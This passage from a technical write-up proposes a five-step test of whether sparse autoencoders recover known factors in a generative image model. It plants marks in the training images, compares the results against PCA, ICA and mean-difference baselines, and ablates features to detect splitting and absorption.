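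One proposed remedy is to give less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more factors. This requires an estimate of how polysemantic each dimension is. Where labels exist, an effective number of factors could provide that estimate. The theory is less discouraging for large hidden layers than for small latent codes, because the same number of active factors overlaps less in a larger space.

### A test procedure

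A convincing test needs factors whose presence in the data is certain, and simpler methods that could recover them too. The following procedure addresses each of the objections:

1. **Plant known factors.** Add small marks to the training images, each in 1 to 5 per cent of them, and train the generative model on the result. Make some marks independent, let two of them usually occur together, and let another occur only when a more common mark is present. Check that the decoder draws all of them.
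2. **Count active features.** Compare the average number per input with half the number of dimensions. If it is higher, the feature strengths may not be unique, and the features are better treated as directions for steering.
3. **Vary the seed and the dictionary size.** Train at least five SAEs for each of several sizes. Match their directions across seeds, and compare the matches with those between random dictionaries of the same size.
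4. **Run simple baselines.** Apply PCA and ICA to the same activations, and calculate a mean-difference direction for each mark. Include the original units as well. Choose the best match for each mark on half of the images and score it on the other half, so that a large dictionary does not benefit from lucky matches.
5. **Ablate the features.** Set each matched feature to zero, add back the reconstruction error, and use a trained predictor to measure the change in every factor. Calculate the effective number of factors from these changes. Then repeat the ablation with random features of similar strength, and with groups of related features to reveal splitting and absorption.

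Known directions can be added to stored activations instead of retraining the model in step 1, which takes less compute. This tests whether the SAE can find superposed directions, but not whether the generative model encodes real factors in superposition.

The marks that occur together test whether the SAE joins correlated factors, and the nested mark tests for absorption. If ICA or a mean-difference direction isolates a mark equally well, the SAE has added little for that factor, although it may still find factors that nobody has labelled. If the SAE misses a mark that the decoder draws clearly, its failure to find a feature for some other factor is no evidence that the model does not represent that factor.
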